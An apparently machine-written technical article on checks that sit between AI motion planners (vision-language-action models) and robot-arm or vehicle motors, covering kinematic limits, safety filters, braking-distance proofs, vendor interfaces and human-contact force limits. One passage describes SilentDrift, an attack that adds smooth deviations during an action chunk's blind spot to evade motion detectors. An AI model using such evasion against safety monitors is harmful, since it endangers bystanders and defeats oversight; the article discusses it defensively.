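# Kinematic constraint checking for robot arms and autonomous vehicles

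## Where a motion check sits between an AI planner and the motors

A motion check is a program or device that tests each movement a planner commands, then passes, alters or blocks it before the motors act. The planner is whatever decides where the machine goes next. It may be a fixed script or a conventional path planner, but increasingly it is a large neural network. A network can command a harmful motion because it misread a camera image, or because someone gave it a bad instruction or tampered with its training data. The check compares the commanded motion (its position, speed, force or path) with limits that people set beforehand.

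Many of the newer planners are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot or vehicle actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes three parts: an encoder that converts the images into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and a decoder that converts the result into motion. For an arm, one action is typically seven numbers, which give a small shift of the hand, a small rotation and a gripper setting. For a car, the output is usually a path with a speed at each point.

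### One command, from instruction to movement

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. Sensors measure the arm and the scene. The model selects an action, a controller computes motor commands from that action and from feedback, and the motors move the arm. The model then uses new measurements to select the next action. The motion check goes between the model and the controller.

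Most current VLA models complicate this by planning several actions at once, called an action chunk. *vla.cpp* (2026) distinguishes the number of actions the model predicts from the number the robot executes before it looks again. The arm in *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026) takes one picture, sends it to a remote server running a seven-billion-parameter model, receives eight actions, and executes them all before taking the next picture. Li and colleagues call the time between pictures a "blind spot" because the model gets no new view of the scene. A motion check that uses fresh measurements at every step still works during this time.

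The check in *ChunkVLA-AM* adds the proposed shift to the hand's current position and rejects the action if the result lies outside an allowed box or below a minimum height. Its only other test rejects any gripper command that is not a valid open-or-close value.

The control loop below the check runs much faster. The Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm, exchanges commands and measurements with an outside computer 1,000 times a second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. A VLA model that produces output a few times a second cannot directly supply commands at that rate, so some component has to fill in the path between the model's points.

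Autoware is an open-source driving system for cars. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator* describes the check as the last module in the planning component. The module receives the finished path and publishes it to the control component, which handles steering and braking. Autoware's modules have standard interfaces, so a developer could put a learned planner in front of the same validator.

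### Kinematic limits and safety envelopes

A kinematic limit is a bound on the machine's own motion, and testing it requires only the command and the machine's state. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists the limits for the arm. The first joint can turn about 166 degrees either way from centre, at up to 150 degrees a second, and the hand can move at up to 3 metres a second. There are also limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Some limits depend on the arm's position. When the first joint is at 143 degrees, Franka's formula lowers its speed limit towards the end stop to a little under 90 degrees a second, so that it has room to brake.

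The check for cars is just as self-contained. Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Checker* computes sideways acceleration as speed squared times the curvature of the path, with a default limit of 9.8 metres per second squared. On a bend with a 20-metre radius, a planned speed of 13 metres per second gives about 8.5 and passes, while 15 gives about 11.3 and fails. Trajectory Supervisor's open-source *SupMod Kinematic Dynamic* also tests turning radius and motor limits using only the vehicle's capabilities.

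Kinematic limits alone do not protect a bystander, because an arm moving at half a metre a second is within its speed limit even if its path crosses somebody's face. To protect people, a check also needs a safety envelope, the set of states in which the machine keeps enough distance from people and objects to avoid harm. The check therefore needs their positions as input.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres a second. The robot covers 0.3 metres in the quarter-second before it reacts and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a margin of 0.2 metres it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If something blocks the sensors' view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the motion should fail the check. But if the robot's map is out of date and shows an open aisle, the motion will pass. Any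 errors in the machine's picture of its surroundings affect an envelope check like this one, but they largely don't affect a kinematic check.

Real systems mix the two. Autoware's validator runs its path-shape tests alongside separate modules for collisions at intersections and from behind, and its inputs include a map, traffic-light states and a cloud of measured obstacle points. The box in *ChunkVLA-AM* is an in-between case. The test uses only the hand's position, but someone had to choose the box and the minimum height for a particular workspace. If someone moves the table, the box is wrong and the check can't detect this.

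### Pass, alter or block

Or lists five possible decisions (authorize, modify, block, fall back, escalate to a human). These reduce to three responses because a blocked command always needs a replacement.

A motion check can let an unsafe command through if its limits are too loose, or if it finds a fault and passes the command anyway. Autoware's path validator generally does the second by default. Autoware's overview describes a validation component that starts an emergency response or makes an alternative path when the planned one is incorrect, but the validator's general setting for an invalid path is 0, which means "publish it as it is", with a diagnostic message. One test, for paths that jump between updates, does trigger a gentle stop by default. The documentation describes option 1 both as sending no path and as sending the last valid one, so an installer would have to read the code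 or try the option to find out which it does.

Altering is the job of a safety filter, a motion check that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one, usually the nearest it can find. In symbols, if the model proposes $u$ and the safe commands form a set $\Omega$, the filter sends

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \in \Omega} \|a - u\|^2 .$$

The cutting robot's software in *DexNinja* (2026) projects each joint command into a set bounded by joint, speed, workspace and collision limits, and repairs or discards knife positions that violate those limits. Franka Robotics offers a milder version, with optional functions that adjust a user's commands until they meet the requirements of the arm's interface.

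Altering actions causes problems that build up over time. After one altered step, the arm is no longer in the position that the rest of the chunk was planned for, and *VLPSA* (2026) gives this compounding error as the reason not to filter each action separately. It instead turns the whole chunk into a path, which a faster filter follows as closely as safety allows. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also filters whole chunks and reports far fewer back-and-forth corrections than with single actions. Li and colleagues describe a slower effect, in which repeated corrections can push the machine into situations unlike any in the model's training data, where its next proposals are likely to be worse.

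A check that blocks commands needs a fallback, an action that engineers have prepared for when a command is rejected. Franka's arm aborts the motion if a command breaks a "necessary" condition, but only adjusts the motion if it breaks a "recommended" one. The client in *ChunkVLA-AM* discards the rest of the chunk and either requests a new one or ends the attempt. A new request may not help much if the scene has not changed, since the model could return the same bad commands.

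A blocked command usually leaves an arm with an unfinished job, but a car has to stop somewhere on the road. Autoware's gentle stop brakes at 1 metre per second squared by default, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs more than 110 metres to stop, and it covers that distance on a path that was valid some moments earlier. A false intervention, in which the check alters or blocks a safe command, can therefore be dangerous on a busy road.

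### Why engineers keep the check outside the model

One reason not to rely only on training the model to respect the limits is that a separate check can be small enough to inspect. An engineer can read the *ChunkVLA-AM* check in a minute and test it at every limit, which nobody can do with seven billion parameters. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, says that driving systems trained end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers cannot verify them part by part. A high probability under the model also does not guarantee safety, Or adds, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong interpretation of a scene.

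An outside check also works the same way whatever caused the bad command. It rejects a hand position below the table whether the cause was glare on the lens, a prank instruction or a planted backdoor. The developer can retrain the model without changing the check, as long as the action format stays the same.

A motion check also passes harmful commands that stay within its limits. Li and colleagues describe SilentDrift, an attack that adds a small, smooth deviation during the blind spot of an action chunk. The deviation starts and ends with zero velocity and acceleration, so detectors that look for physically odd motion miss it. A check that handles only shapes and distances also misses semantic hazards, which come from what an object is or what an action means. According to *CRA* (2026), geometric filters give rigorous guarantees but usually do not distinguish objects by how dangerous they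 are.

A check that sits outside the model is not necessarily simple. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is "AI-based" and tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer may well be a good check, but the argument from readability does not apply to it, and Waymo gives no intervention rate (how often the check alters or blocks a command) that outsiders could use to judge it instead. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo urges on rivals such as Tesla and Wayve also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

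NVIDIA's driving software instead runs a VLA model called Alpamayo alongside a safety-certified perception and planning system. Mercedes-Benz sells this two-part design in its CLA.

### Fast geometry and slow meaning

Timing is the other reason for the split. Li and colleagues sketch a fast loop that tests geometry and corrects commands about 100 times a second, and a slow loop in which a language model interprets the scene and the instruction about once a second. A hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 1 centimetre between fast checks and 1 metre between slow ones. The fast loop therefore has to enforce any limits set in the slow loop, such as keeping the robot well away from a laptop.

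Those rates come from a schematic, and built systems vary widely. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) measured a VLA model that took 243 milliseconds to produce a chunk. The safety calculation took 11 milliseconds, and locating the objects and identifying the target took another 38, so the whole wrapper used 49 of the 50 milliseconds available at 20 cycles a second. Perception therefore accounts for most of the checking time, and a purely kinematic check does not need it.

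The mobile robot in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) runs its controller 60 times a second and queries a vision-language model 12 times a second, without waiting for the answer. The answer adjusts how cautiously the robot approaches obstacles, up to a limit on boldness computed from geometry and speed. *From Words to Safety* (2025) goes further and runs its language module only when a new instruction arrives, while the filter runs at every control step. Waymo reports that vision-language models are also too slow for real-time control on the road, so they supply hints to a faster system.

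### Who controls what

Up to four parties shape what a check does. The model developer chooses the training data, the action format and the chunk length, perhaps without seeing the machine. The machine maker sets the limits that the machine's own controller enforces. Franka, for instance, publishes its limits and suggests narrower ones to users.

The installer fits the tool and sensors, draws the box and sets the thresholds. The thresholds need care because some defaults are very loose. Autoware's default curvature limit, for example, allows a turn with a radius of half a metre. Hyundai Robotics' *Potential Risks* tells installers to add protective measures when the robot's own safety functions leave too much risk in the finished system. Its examples include punctures from sharp tools and fingers pinched against the mounting table.

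The deployer, the organisation that runs the machine at a particular site or on particular roads, decides what work the machine does and who comes near it. In its *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation*, SafeWork NSW, the work-safety regulator of New South Wales, tells the people responsible to reassess the risks as new hazards arise and reminds them that the law requires them to consult affected workers.

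One company can hold several of these roles. Waymo builds the driving model and the layer that checks it, and also runs the ride service. For the CLA, NVIDIA supplies the driving software and Mercedes-Benz builds the car. When more parties are involved, a safe setting depends more on the information each party passes to the next.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can guarantee that a check keeps the machine within a specified set of safe states, as long as certain assumptions hold. Many such proofs use a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states and limits how fast the machine may approach the boundary of the set. For example, Or's warehouse robot stops in time if its brakes slow it at 1.6 metres per second squared. On a wet floor the brakes may not achieve this, and the robot can hit the pallet even though the calculation is correct.

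Controlled tests cast some doubt on such assumptions. Testers know which commands were dangerous, so they can measure coverage (the share and kinds of dangerous commands the check stops) and count false interventions. Their results may not hold for other tasks, machines or attacks, and often come from a simulator.

Operating records from real sites and roads describe the whole system. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, for example, reflect its sensors, planner and validation layer together. Without a log of each time the validation layer intervened, nobody can tell from the mileage what that layer contributed.

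Published documents show what a maker has committed to or what an examiner tested, but their scope needs careful reading. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 117181 0001 Rev. 03* covers the Franka Research 3 arm and controller under a European standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. A VLA model would typically drive that arm through Franka's direct control interface, and Franka Robotics' *FR3 certification remarks* warn that using this interface may deviate from the product manual.

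## Checking a robot arm's own limits: what can be proved

Properties of a motion check are easiest to prove for an arm's own limits, because the calculation needs only the command, the measured joint angles and speeds, and the manufacturer's specifications.

### The limits and how a check tests them

A robot arm normally has limits on each joint's angle, speed, acceleration, jerk and torque (the motor's turning force). Franka Robotics limits every joint of the Franka Research 3 to 10 radians per second squared of acceleration (a radian is about 57 degrees) and 5,000 radians per second cubed of jerk. The torque limit is 87 newton-metres for the four joints nearest the base and 12 for the other three. Jerk is limited because unbounded jerk wears out the joints and can make the arm vibrate (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020, *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*).

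If the planner sends only positions, the check has to work out the rest by subtraction. With $q_k$ for the angle commanded at step $k$ and $\Delta t$ for the time between commands,

$$v_k = \frac{q_k - q_{k-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad a_k = \frac{v_k - v_{k-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_k = \frac{a_k - a_{k-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

Franka's controller does this with a $\Delta t$ of one millisecond, so even small steps can imply large accelerations and jerks. If an arm at rest receives a first step of 0.001 rad, the implied speed is 1 rad/s, which is allowed, but the implied acceleration is 1,000 rad/s², a hundred times the limit. The largest first step that meets the jerk limit is 0.000005 rad. A tiny jump between one action chunk and the next is therefore enough to fail the test.

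A workspace box bounds only the hand's position, $p_{\min} \le p(q) \le p_{\max}$, where $p(q)$ is the position that the joint angles $q$ produce. A seven-joint arm can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so the elbow can be outside the box when the hand is inside. To keep the elbow inside too, an installer has to test more points along the arm or narrow the joint ranges, which Kiemel and Kröger mention as a way to restrict the workspace.

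### From joint motion to hand motion

The software finds $p(q)$ by multiplying one transformation per joint, each made of a rotation and a fixed offset. It converts joint speeds into hand speed with the Jacobian, a matrix $J(q)$ that depends on the arm's pose: $\dot p = J(q)\,\dot q$. At a singular pose, the hand cannot move in at least one direction, whatever the joint speeds. Near such a pose, moving in that direction requires very high joint speeds.

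A flat arm with two links of 0.4 metres shows the effect. If the elbow is bent by an angle $\theta$ from straight, the distance from shoulder to hand is $r = 0.8\cos(\theta/2)$. Differentiating gives the elbow speed needed to push the hand straight outwards:

$$|\dot\theta| = \frac{|\dot r|}{0.4\,\sin(\theta/2)}.$$

Moving the hand at 0.1 m/s, which is slow, requires the elbow joint to turn at about 0.35 rad/s when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, the joint must turn at 2.9 rad/s, which exceeds the 2.62 rad/s that Franka allows for its elbow joint. At 2 degrees, it must turn at over 14 rad/s.

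The Franka arm's angle limits allow it to reach full stretch, which is a singular pose. This happens when its fourth joint is at −0.467 rad, and that joint can move between about −3.08 and −0.12 rad. A check that tests only the hand's speed would pass a command that the joints cannot follow. Franka's controller therefore tests joint angle, speed and acceleration again after converting a hand command into joint motion. According to Franka Robotics, it may also alter a hand command to avoid a singular pose, and the arm then does not go exactly where the planner sent it.

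### A joint that breaks no limit and still cannot stop

Suppose a joint may move at up to 2 rad/s and can brake at 10 rad/s². It is moving at 2 rad/s towards its end stop, 0.15 rad away. Its angle is within range, its speed is within range, and a command to carry on at the same speed asks for no acceleration at all. But stopping from speed $v$ with braking $a$ takes a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 10} = 0.2 \text{ rad}.$$

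The joint has 0.15. Even with full braking from this moment, it reaches the end stop at 1 rad/s.

The remedy is to make the speed limit depend on the distance left. If that distance is $d$, the joint can stop in time only if $v^2/2a \le d$, so the permitted speed is

$$v \le \sqrt{2ad} = \sqrt{2 \times 10 \times 0.15} \approx 1.73 \text{ rad/s}.$$

Franka's position-dependent speed limits use a more conservative version of this formula. For the first joint, Franka assumes braking of only 6 rad/s² and then subtracts 0.66 rad/s from the result. With 0.15 rad left before its position limit, the joint may move at up to about 0.68 rad/s.

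Since many planners can only handle fixed limits, Franka also suggests a narrower angle range with a single top speed for each joint. These speeds don't quite match the position-dependent formula. For the first joint, Franka suggests 2 rad/s up to 2.3476 rad, but the formula gives only 1.92 rad/s at that angle. The other six joints have similar small mismatches. An installer who copies the suggested values should leave a few per cent of margin, or query the arm's own limits through the function Franka supplies.

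### States from which every limit can still be kept

In *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, Zanolli and Del Prete (2023) call a joint's state (its angle and speed) "viable" if some future motion from it keeps every limit. If the controller can change the acceleration at any instant, the viable states are those in which the angle and speed are in range and the joint has enough room to brake before the end stop ahead. Testing a state takes three inequalities. Keeping the joint in viable states guarantees that it can always continue without breaking a limit.

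The obvious alternative, rejecting only accelerations that would break a limit by the next command, works badly, and it gets worse as commands become more frequent. With commands every millisecond, a joint moving at 2 rad/s is about 0.002 rad from its end stop before this one-step test triggers any braking, a hundredth of the distance it needs to stop. Staying within the angle limit then requires far stronger braking than the acceleration limit allows, so no command satisfies both.

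Zanolli and Del Prete also criticize control barrier functions for not handling such conflicts. The criticism is correct for a barrier that encodes only the angle limit. But the barrier $\sqrt{2ad} - v$ also accounts for the acceleration limit, and using it with continuous control removes the conflict.

Real controllers hold each command for a fixed period, so the joint keeps moving while the check waits for its next turn. Del Prete's *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* (2018) supplies exact acceleration bounds for this case. The check looks for the largest acceleration $u$ that leaves the joint in a viable state at the end of the period $\delta t$:

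$$v + u\,\delta t \;\le\; \sqrt{2a\left(d - v\,\delta t - \tfrac{1}{2}u\,\delta t^2\right)}.$$

The check also has to ensure that the joint does not cross a limit partway through the period and come back. Suppose the same joint is moving at 1.7 rad/s, is 0.15 rad from its limit, and receives a command every hundredth of a second. Its speed is below the permitted 1.73 rad/s, but solving the inequality shows that it must already brake at about 6.7 rad/s² or more. If the check waited until the joint reached the permitted speed, braking could start up to one period too late.

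Kiemel and Kröger tested Reflexxes, a motion library that assumes continuous control and so ignores the period between decisions, by always choosing the highest acceleration it allowed. The joint stayed within its limits at 300 decisions a second but broke both its angle and speed limits at 10. VLA models often run nearer the lower rate, so guaranteeing the limits requires either a faster loop or a calculation that accounts for the slow rate.

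Jerk limits also lengthen the stop, because deceleration takes time to build up. With Franka's limit of 5,000 rad/s³ the effect is negligible (0.202 rad instead of 0.2). If the limit is lowered to 50 rad/s³ for smoother motion, the same joint takes 0.4 rad to stop, and $\sqrt{2ad}$ is no longer a safe speed. The stop is even longer if the joint is still speeding up when braking begins. Kiemel and Kröger handle this by calculating the whole braking profile, including the build-up and release, at every decision.

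### When the arm does not do what the calculation assumes

The proofs so far assume that the joint accelerates exactly as commanded. Zanolli and Del Prete instead allow an unknown acceleration error of up to $w$, which reduces the maximum permitted speed to $\sqrt{2(a-w)d}$. If $w$ is a third of the full braking deceleration, the limit for the joint with 0.15 rad left drops to 1.41 rad/s.

In one simulation, a single joint was driven as close as possible to its angle limit while disturbances pushed on it. The earlier method, which assumes no disturbance, let the joint go slightly over the limit with random disturbances and clearly over with the worst case. The new method kept it within the limit both times. In a second simulation, a six-joint model of the Baxter robot was given a target half a radian beyond one joint's range, again with the worst disturbance. The one-step test broke the angle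 and speed limits, the earlier viability method broke them by less, and the new method kept them. The drawback was a stronger oscillation in the acceleration near the limit, which would be undesirable on a real machine, although assuming a longer period reduces it.

These results come from simulations, and someone still has to choose a $w$ large enough to cover sensor noise, delays and errors in the arm's modelled mass. If the installer fits a heavier tool and nobody updates the model, the real error may exceed the assumed one, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

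The braking deceleration $a$ is not strictly constant either, because a motor has a torque limit and uses part of its torque to hold the arm up. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) estimates the available deceleration by subtracting the gravity torque from the torque limit and dividing by the joint's inertia. If a motor can supply 80 newton-metres, gravity takes 64 of them, and the inertia is 2 kilogram metres squared, the result is 8 rad/s². A joint lowering a load at 2 rad/s then needs 0.25 rad to stop instead of 0.2. Supply voltage also limits the motor, and *VRA* (2026) is about the gap between the accelerations that a kinematic calculation allows and those that a voltage-limited motor can produce.

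*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) does the reverse, using a model of the arm's dynamics to convert the viability bounds into torque limits. It also accounts for self-collision by labelling a state safe only if the arm can brake to rest from it without hitting itself. Zanolli and Del Prete say that computing the viable states is extremely hard in the general case, where the acceleration limits vary with the arm's state, and they leave it as an open problem.

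Checking the commanded path also does not guarantee that the arm stays within its limits. *Torque Control with Joints Position and Velocity Limits Avoidance* (2023) points out that even when the path respects every limit, the controller can push the arm past one while reacting to a disturbance or a bad starting position. A deployer who wants the guarantee to cover the arm itself needs to check measured angles and speeds as well as commanded ones.

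### Giving a learned planner only legal choices

Kiemel and Kröger build the limits into the planner's output format. At each decision, their software works out the range of accelerations from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ that keeps every later decision possible. The neural network outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the software converts it:

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}).$$

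Every output, even a random one, is therefore a legal command. Networks trained to move a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm as fast as possible, which pushes the joints towards their limits, generated 1,000 five-second motions for each setting. None of the motions broke a limit at 20 or 240 decisions a second.

They compared this with the usual approach of penalising violations during training. When any violation reduced the reward to zero, 52.7% of the motions at 240 decisions a second still broke a limit. A gradual penalty, which began at half the limit, brought this down to 8%, but the arm then moved at little more than half the speed it reached with their method. The task was simple and the arm was simulated, but the networks didn't reliably learn to stay within the limits even though violations lowered their reward. This is a good reason to enforce limits by calculation and not by training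 alone.

The method doesn't transfer directly to most VLA models, because they output hand movements rather than joint accelerations. A developer would have to change the action format and retrain, or add a conventional check after the model.

### Clamping, slowing down and rejecting

When a command breaks a limit, the check can cut the offending value back to the limit (clamping), carry out the same path more slowly (time scaling), or reject the command. Suppose a planner commands two joints to move at 2 and 1 rad/s, and each has a limit of 1 rad/s. Clamping gives 1 and 1. The first joint was meant to turn twice as far as the second, but now both turn equally far, so the hand leaves the planned path. Time scaling halves both speeds, to 1 and 0.5, so the hand follows the planned path in twice the time.

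Clamping is simple and needs only the current command. But the clamped path may hit an object that the planned path avoided, so any collision test has to come after the clamping.

Time scaling keeps the path fixed as a curve $q(s)$ and changes only how fast $s$ advances. The joint speeds are $q'(s)\,\dot s$ and the accelerations are $q''(s)\,\dot s^2 + q'(s)\,\ddot s$. If the whole motion takes twice as long, speeds fall to a half, accelerations to a quarter and jerk to an eighth. A uniform slowdown also slows parts of the path that were already within the limits, so planners usually let the rate vary. *On the Performance of Jerk-Constrained Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Industrial Manipulators* (2024) divides the path into segments and uses $x = \dot s^2$ as the unknown at each point. The speed, acceleration and torque limits are then linear in $x$, which makes the fastest timing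 within those limits much easier to compute. Jerk limits are not linear in $x$, so including them makes the problem harder.

Slowing down does not make every command feasible. A path that leaves the box or goes past a joint's end stop does so at any speed, and a pose that needs too much torque just to hold the arm up also fails at any speed. An arm that is already moving too fast needs room to slow down along the path. When the arm slows down, anything the planner timed to match it must be retimed too. The controller in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* also postpones a deadline until the gripper can reach its commanded setting.

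When a check rejects a command, the arm follows the planned path only until it starts to brake. Its motion after that depends on the fallback. Stopping also takes distance, so a check that rejects a command at the last moment can leave too little room to brake, as with the joint 0.15 rad from its end stop. Of the three responses, only time scaling keeps the whole planned path. The two widely used interfaces described below mostly clamp or reject.

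### The Franka interface, step by step

The planner's client program runs on an outside computer and has roughly 0.3 milliseconds to compute each command. Before the command leaves that computer, Franka's libfranka library can smooth it with a filter, which does not enforce any limits. The library can then apply a rate limiter, which clamps acceleration and jerk (or, for torque commands, the rate of torque change). Franka's older manual describes the rate limiter as on by default, but according to the libfranka changelog hosted by ROS (Robot Operating System), version 0.10.0 switched it off by default in September 2022. An installer who relies on the older manual may wrongly believe that the rate limiter is running.

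The arm's controller then checks the command against its necessary conditions and can abort the motion if any of them fails. Joint commands must stay within limits on angle, speed, acceleration and jerk. Hand commands must stay within limits on the hand's speed, acceleration and jerk, and pass the joint tests after conversion to joint motion. The motion must also start at the arm's actual position. Franka Robotics lists torque only among the "recommended" conditions, which do not abort the motion. The published conditions don't include a workspace box, so the installer has to add one in separate software.

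If the client sends torques directly, the only necessary condition published is a limit of 1,000 newton-metres per second on how fast the torque changes, and none is listed for angle or speed. The manual warns that driving the arm at full speed against itself in this mode may cause a self-collision, and that the collision monitoring meets no safety norm. A developer who connects a learned policy through the torque interface therefore has to supply the kinematic check.

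If a command doesn't arrive, the controller continues the motion by assuming constant acceleration (or constant torque), and it stops the motion after 20 missing commands. A joint at 2 rad/s covers 0.04 rad in that time, which an installer should add to the braking distance. Occasional losses can also cause a false intervention by making a smooth motion look jerky enough to fail the test. After most errors, the client program can clear the fault and continue without human help.

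### The joint limiter in ros2_control

ros2_control is an open-source framework that connects control programs to many makes of robot. In each cycle, 100 times a second by default, it reads the joints, runs the controllers and writes their commands to the hardware. Its developers added a clamping limiter in July 2024 and built limit enforcement into the framework in April 2025, according to ROS's *Changelog for package joint_limits*.

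According to ros2_control's *JointSaturationLimiter Class Template Reference*, the limiter first uses each joint's angle limit to adjust the requested speed, then applies the speed limit and finally the acceleration limit. Near the end of a joint's range, it reduces speed and acceleration. If the controller commands positions and the measured angle is already out of bounds, the limiter raises an error. ros2_control's *joint_limits_helpers.hpp* sets a tolerance of about half a degree for this check.

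In ros2_control, the setting enforce_command_limits is on by default in the development version, according to its *Controller Manager* page, but off by default in the Jazzy release. An installer can also disable the limits for one joint or one type of command.

The limits come from a description file for the robot, and some may be missing. ros2_control's guide to joint limiting shows a sample start-up message for a joint with an angle range of −1 to 1 rad and a speed limit of 1 rad/s, but with its acceleration, deceleration and jerk limits inactive. Without a deceleration limit, the software cannot calculate a braking distance. If that joint moves at 1 rad/s and the clamp holds its commanded position at the end of the range, the command implies a stop within one 10 ms cycle, which requires braking at 100 rad/s². The guide's section on the limiter's algorithms contains only "tba", so an installer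 has to read the code or test the joint near its end stop to find out how much room the joint needs to stop.

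## Keeping an arm clear of people and objects: what can be proved

A proof that an arm will stay clear of people and objects, unlike a proof about the arm's own limits, depends on measurements of things the robot does not control.

Industrial safety rules offer two ways to protect a person near a moving arm. The arm can stop before anyone reaches it, or move slowly enough that a collision does not hurt. Both methods appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that its contact limits now also appear unchanged in an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots.

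### The separation distance

Suppose a person walks straight towards a moving arm. The arm needs a time $T_r$ to detect the person and react, and it continues at full speed until then. It needs a further time $T_s$ to brake. The person keeps walking throughout, so the gap at the start has to cover everything that both of them travel, plus allowances for measurement:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r .$$

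Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, and $S_s$ is the distance the robot travels while braking. $C$, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) notes that the rule applies to every person in the workspace and every moving part of the robot, so it covers the robot's elbow as well as its hand.

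If the robot brakes at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, and $S_s = v_r T_s/2$. For a person at 1.6 m/s (the specification's default walking speed), a robot at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.3 s, an intrusion distance of 0.2 m and a total position error of 0.1 m:

$$S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 \text{ m}.$$

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of this distance. Delays add a lot to it because the person and the arm both keep moving during them. The 38 milliseconds that *Your Model Already Knows* measured for locating objects would add another 0.1 m here.

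*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to the UR10e, a widely sold collaborative arm, and gets only 0.236 m before adding the allowances for intrusion and the person's position. However, its inputs are inconsistent. It combines a speed of 5 m/s and a stopping time of 0.1 s with a stopping distance of 0.05 m, but an arm that brakes at a constant rate from that speed in that time travels 0.25 m. Correcting this raises the result to about 0.44 m. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds also covers only two of the robot's control cycles. If a camera and its software took another 0.1 s to detect the person, the distance would grow by 0.66 m.

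A check can also use the formula in reverse, to find how fast the robot may move at the current distance $S$. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it in this way. If the robot can brake at $a$, its stopping time is $v_r/a$, and solving for the speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C_{\text{tot}})} - aT_r - v_h ,$$

where $C_{\text{tot}}$ combines the intrusion distance and position errors. The robot in the example brakes at about 3.3 m/s². It may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.19 m away and at about 0.52 m/s when the person is 0.8 m away. At 0.46 m it must already be stationary. A simpler arrangement, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, divides the area into three zones in which the robot runs at full speed, runs at reduced speed or stops.

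### Permitting contact but limiting its force

People who work closely with an arm are often within half a metre of it, so an arm that always had to stop before touching them would barely move. The specification's other method lets the arm touch people as long as the impact stays below a force limit for the body part it hits.

The calculation treats the arm and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with the tissue between them acting as a spring of stiffness $k$. The arm arrives at speed $v$ and pushes into the tissue. It slows down while the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force peaks. Subtracting the energy of the two masses moving together from the arm's original energy gives the energy stored in the tissue:

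$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal at the maximum permitted force gives the permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}} .$$

For a hand, the specification gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists. The force limit is 280 newtons in the first half-second of contact and 140 newtons after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The specification takes the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.545 kg for a Franka Panda, an arm similar to the Research 3, with no gripper. The combined mass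 $\mu$ is then 0.541 kg, and

$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.541 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.39 \text{ m/s}.$$

This assumes that the hand can recoil. If the arm comes down on a hand resting on a table, the hand cannot move away, and the tissue must absorb all of the arm's energy. The calculation then uses the arm's full effective mass in place of $\mu$. With the 140-newton limit for sustained contact, the permitted speed falls to about 0.22 m/s.

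Zanella and colleagues argue that installers should use this stricter calculation wherever the arm could trap someone. On their reading, the specification lowers only the force limit when a body part is trapped, and still assumes the body part can recoil. That would permit 0.69 m/s for the hand, more than three times the speed the stricter calculation allows.

A heavier robot makes little difference to the speed limit for a free hand, because $\mu$ depends mostly on the hand's small mass. The UR10e's moving parts weigh about 30 kg, so its effective mass is 15 kg. This gives a limit of 1.35 m/s for a free hand and 0.13 m/s for a trapped one.

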